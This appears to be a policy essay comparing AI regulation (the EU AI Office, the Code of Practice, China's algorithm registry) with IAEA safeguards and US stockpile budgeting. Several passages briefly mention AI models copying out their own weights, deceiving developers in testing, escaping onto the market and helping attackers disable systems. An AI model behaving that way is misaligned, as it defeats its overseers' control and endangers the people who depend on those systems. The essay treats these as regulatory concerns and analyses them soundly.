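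The office took about two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission said that it would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). A year after opening, it had just over 100 (data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office*). In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of Parliament that the figure had passed 140, with more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of these have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, 2026). If they are in addition to the 140, the office has about 180.

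Outsiders think this is too few. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes one explanation, that few suitable people both hold European citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels. The British institute had about 250 staff by August 2025. Around 90 were technical, roughly twice the number of people in the AI Office's safety unit.

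The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has said that its everyday approach will change little. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the office's "first tool of choice" and keeps fines and withdrawals for cases where talking fails. This is sensible for an office with forty safety staff, but it makes the office dependent on what developers choose to explain.

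### The Code of Practice

The act states the frontier duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act.

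The safety and security chapter calls for each developer to write a framework for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must address four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Before releasing a model, the developer reports its tests and safeguards to the AI Office, and in most cases it must bring in outside evaluators.

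The chapter also fixes part of the incident definition. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including when someone steals the model's weights or the model copies them out itself. They must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

The weakness of the Act's frontier-model duties is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable and gives its reasons. The AI Office can dispute those reasons, but it has no numerical limit to enforce.

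The chapter gave less attention to present harms. In March 2025, members of Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that a draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version still left discrimination off the list of risks that must be assessed. Here the newer frontier-model duties drew attention away from harms the older law covered, whereas critics of misaimed capacity usually fear the opposite.

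Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### The first requests, and models that were never on sale

The AI Office used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission skipped some developers because it had been talking closely with them for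 months.

The same week, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these firms had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. Regulators can count missing summaries much more easily than weak safeguards.

The requests about safety followed the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November the office asked both companies more specific questions, about how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission had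 learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing.

Whether the act covers these incidents is disputed. Product-safety law normally applies once a product goes on sale, because a faulty product still in the factory cannot harm consumers. The act accordingly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think this exemption covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

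The official's reading is reasonable as a matter of policy, and a court might accept it. But under that reading, the act would not cover a model that deceives its developer inside the laboratory until the model escaped or went on sale.

### The Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties for general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025, so they stayed in force, and the AI Office gained its power to fine on schedule.

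Lawmakers postponed the original law but not the added frontier-model duties. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending text circulated by the Council of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national bodies. The frontier duties needed neither, since the Code was ready and the Commission was the only enforcer. The different treatment therefore has a practical explanation, though it may also reflect stronger political support for the frontier duties.

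The two layers also have different opponents. High-risk duties fall on many European firms, most of them small, while systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese. In July 2025, however, more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year halt that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, then a few months later proposed delaying only the high-risk duties.

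Lawmakers also remained concerned about present harms. Although the Omnibus delayed a complicated compliance regime, they used it to move quickly on simple bans that almost nobody would defend breaking. These prohibit AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and take effect on 2 December 2026.

For the AI Office, what the changes added may matter more than what they removed. The Commission wanted to centralise enforcement, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that it planned to hire 53 people for the extra work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the office now polices AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those inside very large platforms and search engines. It has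 also opened an online complaint tool. A unit that tests for loss of control therefore shares its directors with colleagues who will receive complaints about unlabelled chatbots every day.

### A century of Dutch building rules

The AI Act is too new to show how layered laws turn out over decades. Van der Heijden's *Looking Differently at Legal Change* (2016) follows Dutch construction regulation from the Housing Act of 1901, which aimed to end the use of unfit housing. The act required every municipality to write building rules, but municipalities did not have to enforce them until 1921.

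Parliament and ministers extended the act to all buildings in 1931. In 1956 they issued national rules that overrode local ones, but to avoid a fight they let municipalities add their own requirements, which defeated much of the purpose. A new Housing Act in 1962 again left municipalities to write the rules, and builders did not get a single national code until 1992.

A law for better housing became, in part, a law that protected builders from arbitrary municipal officials. Nobody had to repeal the original purpose, because each addition served other people's aims. Van der Heijden describes this as conversion that began with layering.

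Enforcement was the weak point. After a series of fatal accidents, including a 2003 balcony collapse that killed two people, inquiries blamed poor inspection. The inspectors' association replied that its members could not supervise everything, and wrote a protocol that focused on the riskiest work and reduced about 3,000 rules to 100 inspection points. The responsible minister accepted this as adequate. In van der Heijden's account, this made the Housing Act partly symbolic, because all parties had now formally agreed that it could not be fully enforced.

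The EU's version of this problem is clearest in the high-risk layer, where 27 countries must staff their own authorities. If those authorities are still understaffed in December 2027, they may settle on a short list of checks, as the Dutch did. The frontier layer is less exposed because it has one enforcer and few companies to watch. But the same could happen there if an understaffed AI Office came to accept whatever its dialogues with developers produced as the standard.

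The comparison is limited because Dutch law dealt with buildings throughout, so the case does not show what happens when a new layer of rules brings in a very different danger. The theory is also loose. Van der Heijden describes the inspection protocol as drift, then says it could equally be called exhaustion, in which behaviour that the rules permit gradually undermines them. An earlier version of the study, *Through Thelen's Lens*, concluded that the theory offers a useful common language but lacks predictive power.

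### Would a separate law have been better?

The 2021 bill may have been a lucky opportunity, letting lawmakers regulate frontier models years earlier than if they had started from scratch. It is also possible that a dedicated law would have fitted the danger better and arrived just as soon. The record of other EU digital laws gives a rough test of which view is right about the timing.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Time taken |
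|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | 51 months |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | 22 months |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 months |
| AI liability directive | September 2022 | Never; withdrawn in 2025 | None |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

If the Commission had started drafting a frontier-model law when ChatGPT appeared and taken a year, it would have proposed the law around December 2023. The EU would then have adopted it in October 2025 at the speed of the Digital Services Act, 16 months after the AI Act, or in February 2027 at the speed of the AI Act.

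The AI Office had to wait 26 months after the AI Act's adoption for its enforcement powers, while the Digital Services Act began to bind the largest platforms about ten months after its own adoption. A separate law that was adopted and took effect as quickly as the Digital Services Act would have been enforceable in August 2026, the same month as the AI Act. But that would have required everything to go well. The June 2024 elections would have interrupted the negotiations, and the new Commission then promised lighter regulation. The AI liability directive, a separate and more modest AI law, failed in those conditions. The main advantage of putting the frontier duties in the AI Act was probably that they were adopted while a majority still supported them.

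A dedicated law would also have improved the fit less than it might seem. It could have set its own penalties and its own triggers, including a model's use inside the company that built it, and it would not have come up for amendment each time someone wanted to ease the rules for hiring software. But it would almost certainly have rested on Article 114 too, because the treaties leave national security to the member states and offer no other obvious basis for such a law. It would therefore have had the same single-market limits, which come more from legislating at EU level than from adding duties to an existing law.

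The exemption for testing is different, since a separate law could have left it out. Lawmakers could have required reports from the start of a large training run, on the grounds that a sale usually follows. How much the exemption weakens the act depends on whether the EU's judges accept the Commission's reading of the Hugging Face case. If they reject it, the act will not cover the kind of incident that worried regulators most in 2026, and Parliament and the Council will have to amend the exemption.

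## Registries and inspections: what a regulator can see

The European Commission learned of some AI incidents through the press, and more staff or heavier fines would not have prevented this. A regulator can demand a document only if it has reason to think the document exists, and that reason usually comes from routine filings and inspections.

What a regulator routinely sees depends on who must file, what the form covers and whether inspectors may check the answers. When the target changes, the form is the easiest of these to change, because officials can often add a question themselves. Requiring filings from companies that never had to file, or sending inspectors into buildings they had no right to enter, is harder because it takes new legal rights. In the best-documented case of such a change, the regulator had to get those rights from the governments it was inspecting.

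### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Each country signs a safeguards agreement, declares its uranium and plutonium, and lets inspectors compare the declaration with what is there. The method resembles a financial audit, as Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1999). Its central calculation is

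material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, roughly the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb. Now suppose the government builds a second plant and feeds it undeclared uranium. The first plant's accounts still balance, so the calculation gives zero, and sending more inspectors to repeat it would not reveal the second plant.

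According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010), Iraq did some of its secret weapons work at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The standard agreement limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities and gave the agency little information about the rest of the country. Goldschmidt wrote that the system had relied on the tacit assumption that each country's declaration was complete.

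IAEA inspectors discovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991, soon after the Gulf War. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms had given them far wider access than a safeguards agreement did, and intelligence agencies told them where to look. Before then, a lack of access and leads had limited the agency more than its inspectors' skills had.

### What the IAEA could change without asking

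The agency then set out to find material and activities that countries had never declared, as well as checking that declared material stayed where it should. Some of this needed no new treaty. In 1992 the agency began asking countries for the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Until then, they could usually wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

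Inspectors also began wiping surfaces for microscopic particles, which can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby. The old agreements allowed this in places they could already access. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* lists satellite imagery as another tool that fell within existing authority.

The agency also learned more from information it already had. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, credits closer attention to discrepancies with exposing serious inconsistencies in North Korea's declared programme by 1993, which intelligence services had missed. But North Korea refused when the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspect sites, although the agency had always had that right on paper. Old records could raise suspicions about the new target, but the agency needed access to confirm them.

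Much of the old system carried over. The agency kept its inspectors and gave them more training. It kept checking nuclear accounts, which Goldschmidt still called the cornerstone of the system, and analysed the new samples in its own laboratory and those of member states. It also relied on existing legal agreements, because the new protocol adds to a country's safeguards agreement and cannot stand alone. The agency did this on a budget that had hardly grown in real terms since the late 1980s, while it had more and more countries and facilities to inspect.

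### What needed consent, and how long it took

The IAEA also wanted information about a country's whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and about related research and factories that make sensitive equipment. It wanted short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site as well. The agency could not give itself these rights, but the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997, provided for them.

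That was six years after the discovery in Iraq. Most of the delay came from legal analysis, field trials and consultation with governments. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) reports that the final negotiation was quite short because the agency's staff arrived with a nearly complete draft.

Each country then had to accept the protocol separately. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which lists the dates for every country, shows how much the wait varied. Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force that December. Armenia signed six days after Australia but didn't bring its protocol into force until June 2004. The board approved a protocol for Algeria in 2004, but Algeria signed it only in 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

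Eight additional protocols were in force by December 1999. On 30 June 2025 there were 144, and 47 countries with safeguards agreements still had none, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Guinea and Somalia have since joined, which makes 146 if nothing else has changed.

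After a country accepts the protocol, the agency still has to evaluate the country's whole nuclear programme before concluding that all of its nuclear material is in peaceful use. By June 2026 the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol in force. For most others it can draw conclusions only about the material they declared, as it did before 1991.

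Smaller fixes were also slow. The IAEA had excused countries with very little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. By its own account, its board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. But each country had to agree to the change, and thirteen still had the old text twenty years later.

The protocol also depends on consent, and a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Some governments refuse on principle. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. Russia supports wider adoption but insists that it stay voluntary. A nuclear deal that the United States has proposed with Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*).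 That would give inspectors faster access to the kind of site they could already visit in Iraq. A paper from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, argues that suppliers should refuse to sell nuclear goods to countries without the protocol.

A national AI regulator has an easier task than the IAEA, because one statute can bind every developer in the country at once. The IAEA's timetable is therefore a poor forecast for a national agency. It is a better guide to cases where governments try to inspect one another's AI developers, or where a developer keeps its largest training runs abroad. A regulator can also lose information it already had. In 2025, the IAEA could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, because Iran would not cooperate.

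The agency also changed how it decides where to look. For each country, it now works out the possible routes to a bomb, including secret ones, and estimates how long each would take. Experts from thirteen countries helped it define a model secret facility with standard processing times. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and the agency puts more effort into shorter routes and more sensitive materials. By mid-2025 it had written or updated plans based on this analysis for 45 countries, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. The new target therefore required better analysis and a different selection of visits, but hardly any additional ones.

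### China's algorithm registry

China has a similar problem with a form rather than an inspection. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were choosing what people read. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the country's first binding rules on algorithms to this episode. The rules, issued in December 2021, created a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

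In China, developers must register an algorithm if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They describe how they trained it and how they use it, name the datasets, and submit a security assessment. The regulator publishes a shortened version of the filing. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) treats the registry as an early experiment in whether officials can gain any real insight into how algorithms work.

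The regulator reused the registry quickly. In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it finalized a rule requiring providers of "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, to file there too. In April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI that relied on the same registry. The final version that July was much less strict about what models may produce but kept the filing requirement. Sheehan compares reusable tools like this to scaffolding, because each new rule takes less work than the last. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a later paper by Sheehan, calls the registry a cornerstone of the country's AI governance.

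The registry does not fully explain this speed. The Cyberspace Administration can issue rules without a vote in a legislature, so it would probably have moved faster than the European Union even without it. This was also an easy case because controlling information remained a central aim as the technology changed from recommendations to deepfakes to chatbots, and the same officials could judge whether a chatbot's answer was politically acceptable. Sheehan expected the regulator's lead to weaken as AI policy moved away from online content, its main area of expertise.

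### What the Chinese filings test

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public applies to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which sends the application to the central office for approval. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a WIRED report, developers must show how their product avoids 31 categories of risk, from age and gender discrimination to "violating core socialist values".

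The 31 categories come from a technical standard of February 2024. Eight concern political or otherwise forbidden content, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, personal rights such as privacy and reputation, and accuracy. None covers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or get around its developer's controls. The standard did advise developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks.

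The test also suits a content regulator. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 categories and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, so it can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the bad answers are rude remarks about people from one province, but a single correct and complete answer about nerve agents could be worse than the other 99 combined.

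Chinese policy documents address catastrophic risks more directly than the filings do. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a group of Chinese institutions published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI systems and that AI could make it easier to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so by itself it adds no question to the filing. The filings still mainly test for prohibited content, and a substantial second part covers discrimination and other harms to individuals.

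The Cyberspace Administration could fairly easily add a 32nd category on weapons, but finding people who could judge the answers would be harder. The scope of the rules is also a problem. They apply to services offered to the public, so a company that develops a powerful model and uses it only internally does not have to file.

The approval step is the most useful part of the Chinese system for this purpose. Companies already expect to wait for permission before releasing a chatbot, and officials already have contacts at each company. California has incident reports and published safety policies for frontier models, but no approval step. If the Chinese government became alarmed about catastrophic risk, it could use this step within weeks, though at first it might have to refuse models without knowing which ones were dangerous.

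### The fields compared

The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems, part of the AI Act's original layer, shows what a registry of uses holds. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the part of the act that sets out the form, has thirteen fields for a company that sells such a system:

- contact details for the company, for anyone who files on its behalf and for its representative in the EU (three fields);
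- the system's trade name;
- its intended purpose;
- a "basic and concise description" of its data and how it works;
- whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled;
- the details of any safety certificate, and a scanned copy (two fields);
- the member states where it is available;
- the company's declaration that the system complies;
- instructions for use;
- an optional web address.

Public bodies that use these systems file a shorter form, with summaries of their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

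A regulator of catastrophic risk would start from the ways a model could cause mass harm, much as the IAEA starts from routes to a bomb. It would want to know when a developer trains a very large model, what that model can do, whether someone could steal it, how the developer uses it before release, and what has already gone wrong. It would also need to know whom to call and who depends on the model. The table compares these needs with the EU register and the Chinese filings. The ratings in the last column are judgments.

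| What the regulator needs | EU register of high-risk uses | Chinese filings | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Name and contact details of the company selling the system | Name and details of the company offering the service | Good, if that company also trained the model |
| Training runs: size, date, place | Short description of data and logic | Datasets and a description of the training | Slight |
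| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Certificate and declaration of compliance | Answers tested in 31 categories | None in the EU, slight in China |
| Security of model weights | Nothing | General security assessment | None in the EU, slight in China |
| Use inside the developer's company | Nothing, unless the use is itself high-risk | Nothing, since only public services file | Almost none |
| Incidents and near misses | Whether the system has been recalled | No regular field | Slight |
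| Who depends on the model | Purpose, countries and some public users | Purpose of the service | Partial |

The overlap is weakest for the information that would give the earliest warning. A training run, a worrying test result or a theft of weights can happen before anyone sells a product, but the EU form is designed for existing products. Regulators in Europe and some American states now get part of this information separately, through the AI Office's dealings with developers and the reports required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

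The act has a precedent for registering something before it goes on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex IX* reproduces the form that companies use to register real-world tests of high-risk systems, which gives each test a unique EU-wide identification number. Lawmakers could use a similar form for large training runs, but they would have to amend the act because the current form applies only to high-risk uses.

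The register of uses would be most helpful after something goes wrong. Suppose testers discover that a popular model will help attackers shut down the systems it runs on. The government would want to know within hours which hospitals, employers and public offices have built it into their software. The register lists such systems by purpose and country, but it has no field for the underlying model, so officials would have to ask each company. Adding that field would probably do more to reduce catastrophic risk than any other change to the form. Systems used in critical infrastructure go into national registers, so national authorities would need to add the field there too.

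Recent changes have reduced what regulators can see. A company can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules even though its purpose is on the list, but it must then file a short entry naming the exemption it relies on. The Digital Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise the grounds for that decision and to list the countries where the system is available. The authorities can still see that a company has claimed an exemption, but they have to ask the company why. The change saves companies some paperwork and may do no harm in most cases, but it makes mistaken claims harder to spot.

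Both registers also share the weakness of nuclear safeguards before 1991, because they rely on what is declared, in this case by companies. If a developer leaves a training run off a form, nothing in the register will show that it is missing. The IAEA responded to this problem by comparing declarations with information from other sources. By late 1999, 52 countries, including the main nuclear suppliers, were voluntarily reporting their trade in nuclear material and specialised equipment. If a supplier reported a sale of equipment that did not match the buyer's declaration, the agency had a reason to ask questions.

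For AI, the equivalent records would cover chip sales, export licences and data centre electricity use. Customs services, trade ministries and energy regulators already hold some of these, though they collected them for other purposes. Such records can show that a company has enough computing power for a very large training run, and perhaps that its chips were busy for three months. They can't show what the company trained or what the model can do, so a regulator would still need the right to inspect the company.

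## Budgets and the groups that defend them

A government that wants more inspections for a new risk has to enlarge its budget or take the money from other work. The second option looks cheaper, but the people who benefit from the present spending will usually object, and they may be better organised than those who would gain from the change.

### How a programme acquires defenders

Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that later decide its fate. Pierson set out the idea in a 1993 article. When a government pays or protects a group, the group has something to lose, and often the money to hire people who watch for threats to that benefit. Its members get to know one another and the officials who run the programme. When priorities change, the group defends the programme, while the people who would gain from the change may not know that they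 would. The groups that gain from an agency's present work and defend it are its constituency.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell tested this on American pensions in a 2003 book. As Social Security grew, older Americans became some of the country's most active citizens, and when President Reagan proposed cuts in 1981 they wrote to Congress in large numbers. Poorer pensioners, who depend most on the programme, were especially active in defending it, which suggests that retirees' spare time and money don't fully explain their activism.

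Feedback can also be weak. Joe Soss found in the 1990s that people on cash welfare, whose caseworkers had great power over them, tended to conclude that complaining to the government was useless. People on disability insurance, who had easier dealings with officials, did not. So a programme gains defenders when its beneficiaries have a lot at stake and reason to think officials will listen.

### Anthrax vaccine and the missing masks

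The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies. Congress first funded it in 1998, out of concern about chemical and biological attacks. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, a 2002 law gave it the task of protecting Americans' health in a bioterrorist attack "or other public health emergency". According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), later laws and events moved its focus from bioterrorism to all hazards, including new diseases and natural disasters.

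GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services spent nearly $5 billion from its ordinary budget on supplies for the Strategic National Stockpile between the 2015 and 2021 fiscal years. Three quarters of this spending still went to smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

Emergent BioSolutions made the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. In 2011 it won a contract worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses over five years (Powers 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). That is about $28 a dose and up to $250 million a year, or about 80 cents per American. A company would work hard to keep $250 million a year, while few people would write to Congress over 80 cents.

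Emergent spent more than $3.2 million on lobbying in 2011, according to Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine*. This is little more than 1% of what the contract could bring in each year. ProPublica's *Lobbying by EMERGENT BIOSOLUTIONS, INC. (formerly BioPort Corporation)* lists the company's disclosures, which name bills including the First Responder Anthrax Preparedness Act, a plan to offer the vaccine to emergency workers.

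In March 2021 the New York Times reported that nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's annual budget over the previous decade had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccines, and that requests for masks and other protective equipment had repeatedly lost out (Becker's Hospital Review, *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*). The investigation drew on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. President Biden cancelled a visit to one of Emergent's plants, and his administration announced an audit of the stockpile.

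During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government sent out 85 million N95 respirators from the stockpile, the close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles. The manufacturers' trade association urged the government to restock at once, but officials never replaced most of the masks, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. About 13 million were left when COVID-19 arrived, and HHS did not place its first bulk order until 12 March 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Hospitals soon told staff to wear one mask for days.

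Mask makers had lobbied too, but they failed where Emergent succeeded, probably in part because they had other customers. A mask company would like a government order but can also sell to hospitals and builders, whereas a company that sells anthrax vaccine has hardly any buyers besides the government.

Others explain the shortage differently. Gregory Burel, who ran the stockpile from 2007 until January 2020, blamed Congress for not paying to replace the masks, according to the Washington Examiner. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* notes that former managers also say the stockpile was only meant to supplement the states' own supplies. The inspector general mentioned the reliance on foreign factories and just-in-time suppliers, and found that the stockpile's planning concentrated on deliberate attacks and influenza.

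These explanations are compatible with the lobbying one. A small budget does the most harm to items that no powerful group defends. At an assumed bulk price of a dollar each, replacing all 85 million masks would have cost $85 million, about 7% of the maximum value of the 2011 vaccine contract, plus storage. The masks would have run out quickly in 2020, but hospitals would have started with more than six times as many.

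There was also a respectable case for buying the vaccine. An anthrax attack could kill a great many people, and without government orders probably nobody would make a vaccine against it. A planner with limited money might reasonably have left masks to the market, which ordinarily supplies them, but this reasoning was flawed because in a pandemic every country wants masks in the same week.

### What biodefence gave the COVID-19 response

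The inspector general found that the stockpile distributed its limited supplies effectively in early 2020, following procedures it already had. It had warehouses across the country, a system for tracking stock, agreed delivery points and teams that could help the states, all of which were useful for any kind of supplies.

HHS then spent $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief funds on the stockpile in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, mostly for ventilators and protective equipment, GAO reports. That is more than it had spent from its ordinary budget in seven years. Congress avoided a fight over the anthrax money by adding to the budget instead of redirecting it. Adding money is easier in a disaster than beforehand.

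Other parts of the biodefence system helped with COVID-19 vaccines. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund medicines for health emergencies when companies would not develop them alone. When COVID-19 arrived, BARDA already had scientists, contract officers and experience of paying for large trials. In April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's vaccine. The Pentagon's research agency had backed the company's messenger RNA technology in 2013, partly in the hope of responding quickly to unknown germs.

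Emergent's record in the pandemic was worse. In 2012 HHS had chosen the company to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for emergencies, and in 2020 the government used the plant to make COVID-19 vaccines. Workers mixed up ingredients for two vaccines and ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's.

The biodefence investments that helped most in 2020 were not tied to one germ, and planners now say they want more of this kind. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the stockpile, estimates what the government should spend on biodefence supplies and research over five years. Its latest plan puts about 65% of the total into emerging diseases and measures that work against many threats (ASPR 2026). These are stated needs, not money that Congress has provided, and ASPR says in the same plan that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with its requirements.

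For AI, the equivalent of a warehouse system would be secure computers for testing models, contracts with outside experts and a way to pay them quickly. A budget for these would survive a change of target better than a budget for ten thousand audits of hiring software.

### Do agencies live forever?

If constituencies were as strong as the anthrax case suggests, agencies would rarely disappear. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book on American agencies seemed to confirm this. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 (15%) had disappeared by 1973. Some accounts give 27 out of 421 (6%) because they also count agencies founded after 1923 that still existed in 1973.

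Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. He compared the agencies that existed on two dates, so one founded in 1933 and closed in 1943 didn't appear at all. Many agencies were this short-lived. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted twelve years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007.

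Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted every agency he could find that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had closed by 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article gives 62%. Agencies were more likely to close once their opponents took power.

These closures mean less than they seem to because, as Lewis says, the government usually transfers a closed agency's functions to another one. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

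Anthony Downs and others held the older theory that agencies become safer every year as their ties to their clients grow stronger. This is policy feedback applied to agencies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) tested the theory by estimating the hazard of termination, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies reach age five and four close within the year, the hazard for that year is 4%.

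If Downs was right, an agency's hazard of being closed should be highest when it is new and fall from then on. Carpenter and Lewis expected it to rise first, because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. Politicians therefore wait to see how an agency performs, and they learn this slowly, mostly from scandals and failures.

In their most flexible model, an agency's odds of closure in its fifth year are about twice as high as in its first year or after its twentieth. The early rise is uncertain, since the difference between the first and fifth years is only just significant at the 10% level. The later fall is uneven, with odds in years 18 and 19 about as high as in year five. But models that assume a smooth curve also show a rise and then a fall, with the peak between years five and twelve.

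Many AI bodies date from 2023 and 2024, so if they follow the American pattern, the years when they are most at risk of being closed will begin at the end of this decade. A government that wants to close or merge one will probably find it easier then than in 2045. But closures may not come during budget cuts. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was large, perhaps because closing them costs money at first.

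An agency's survival does not show that its mission stayed the same. FEMA, for example, kept its name while its focus moved from nuclear war to floods and then to terrorism. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter* (2016), Boin, Kofman and colleagues read the mission statements of 142 independent American agencies from 1933 to 2011. On average, an agency made a small change to its mission every five years and a larger one every twenty, but 42 agencies never changed their mission and 13 changed it at least twenty times.

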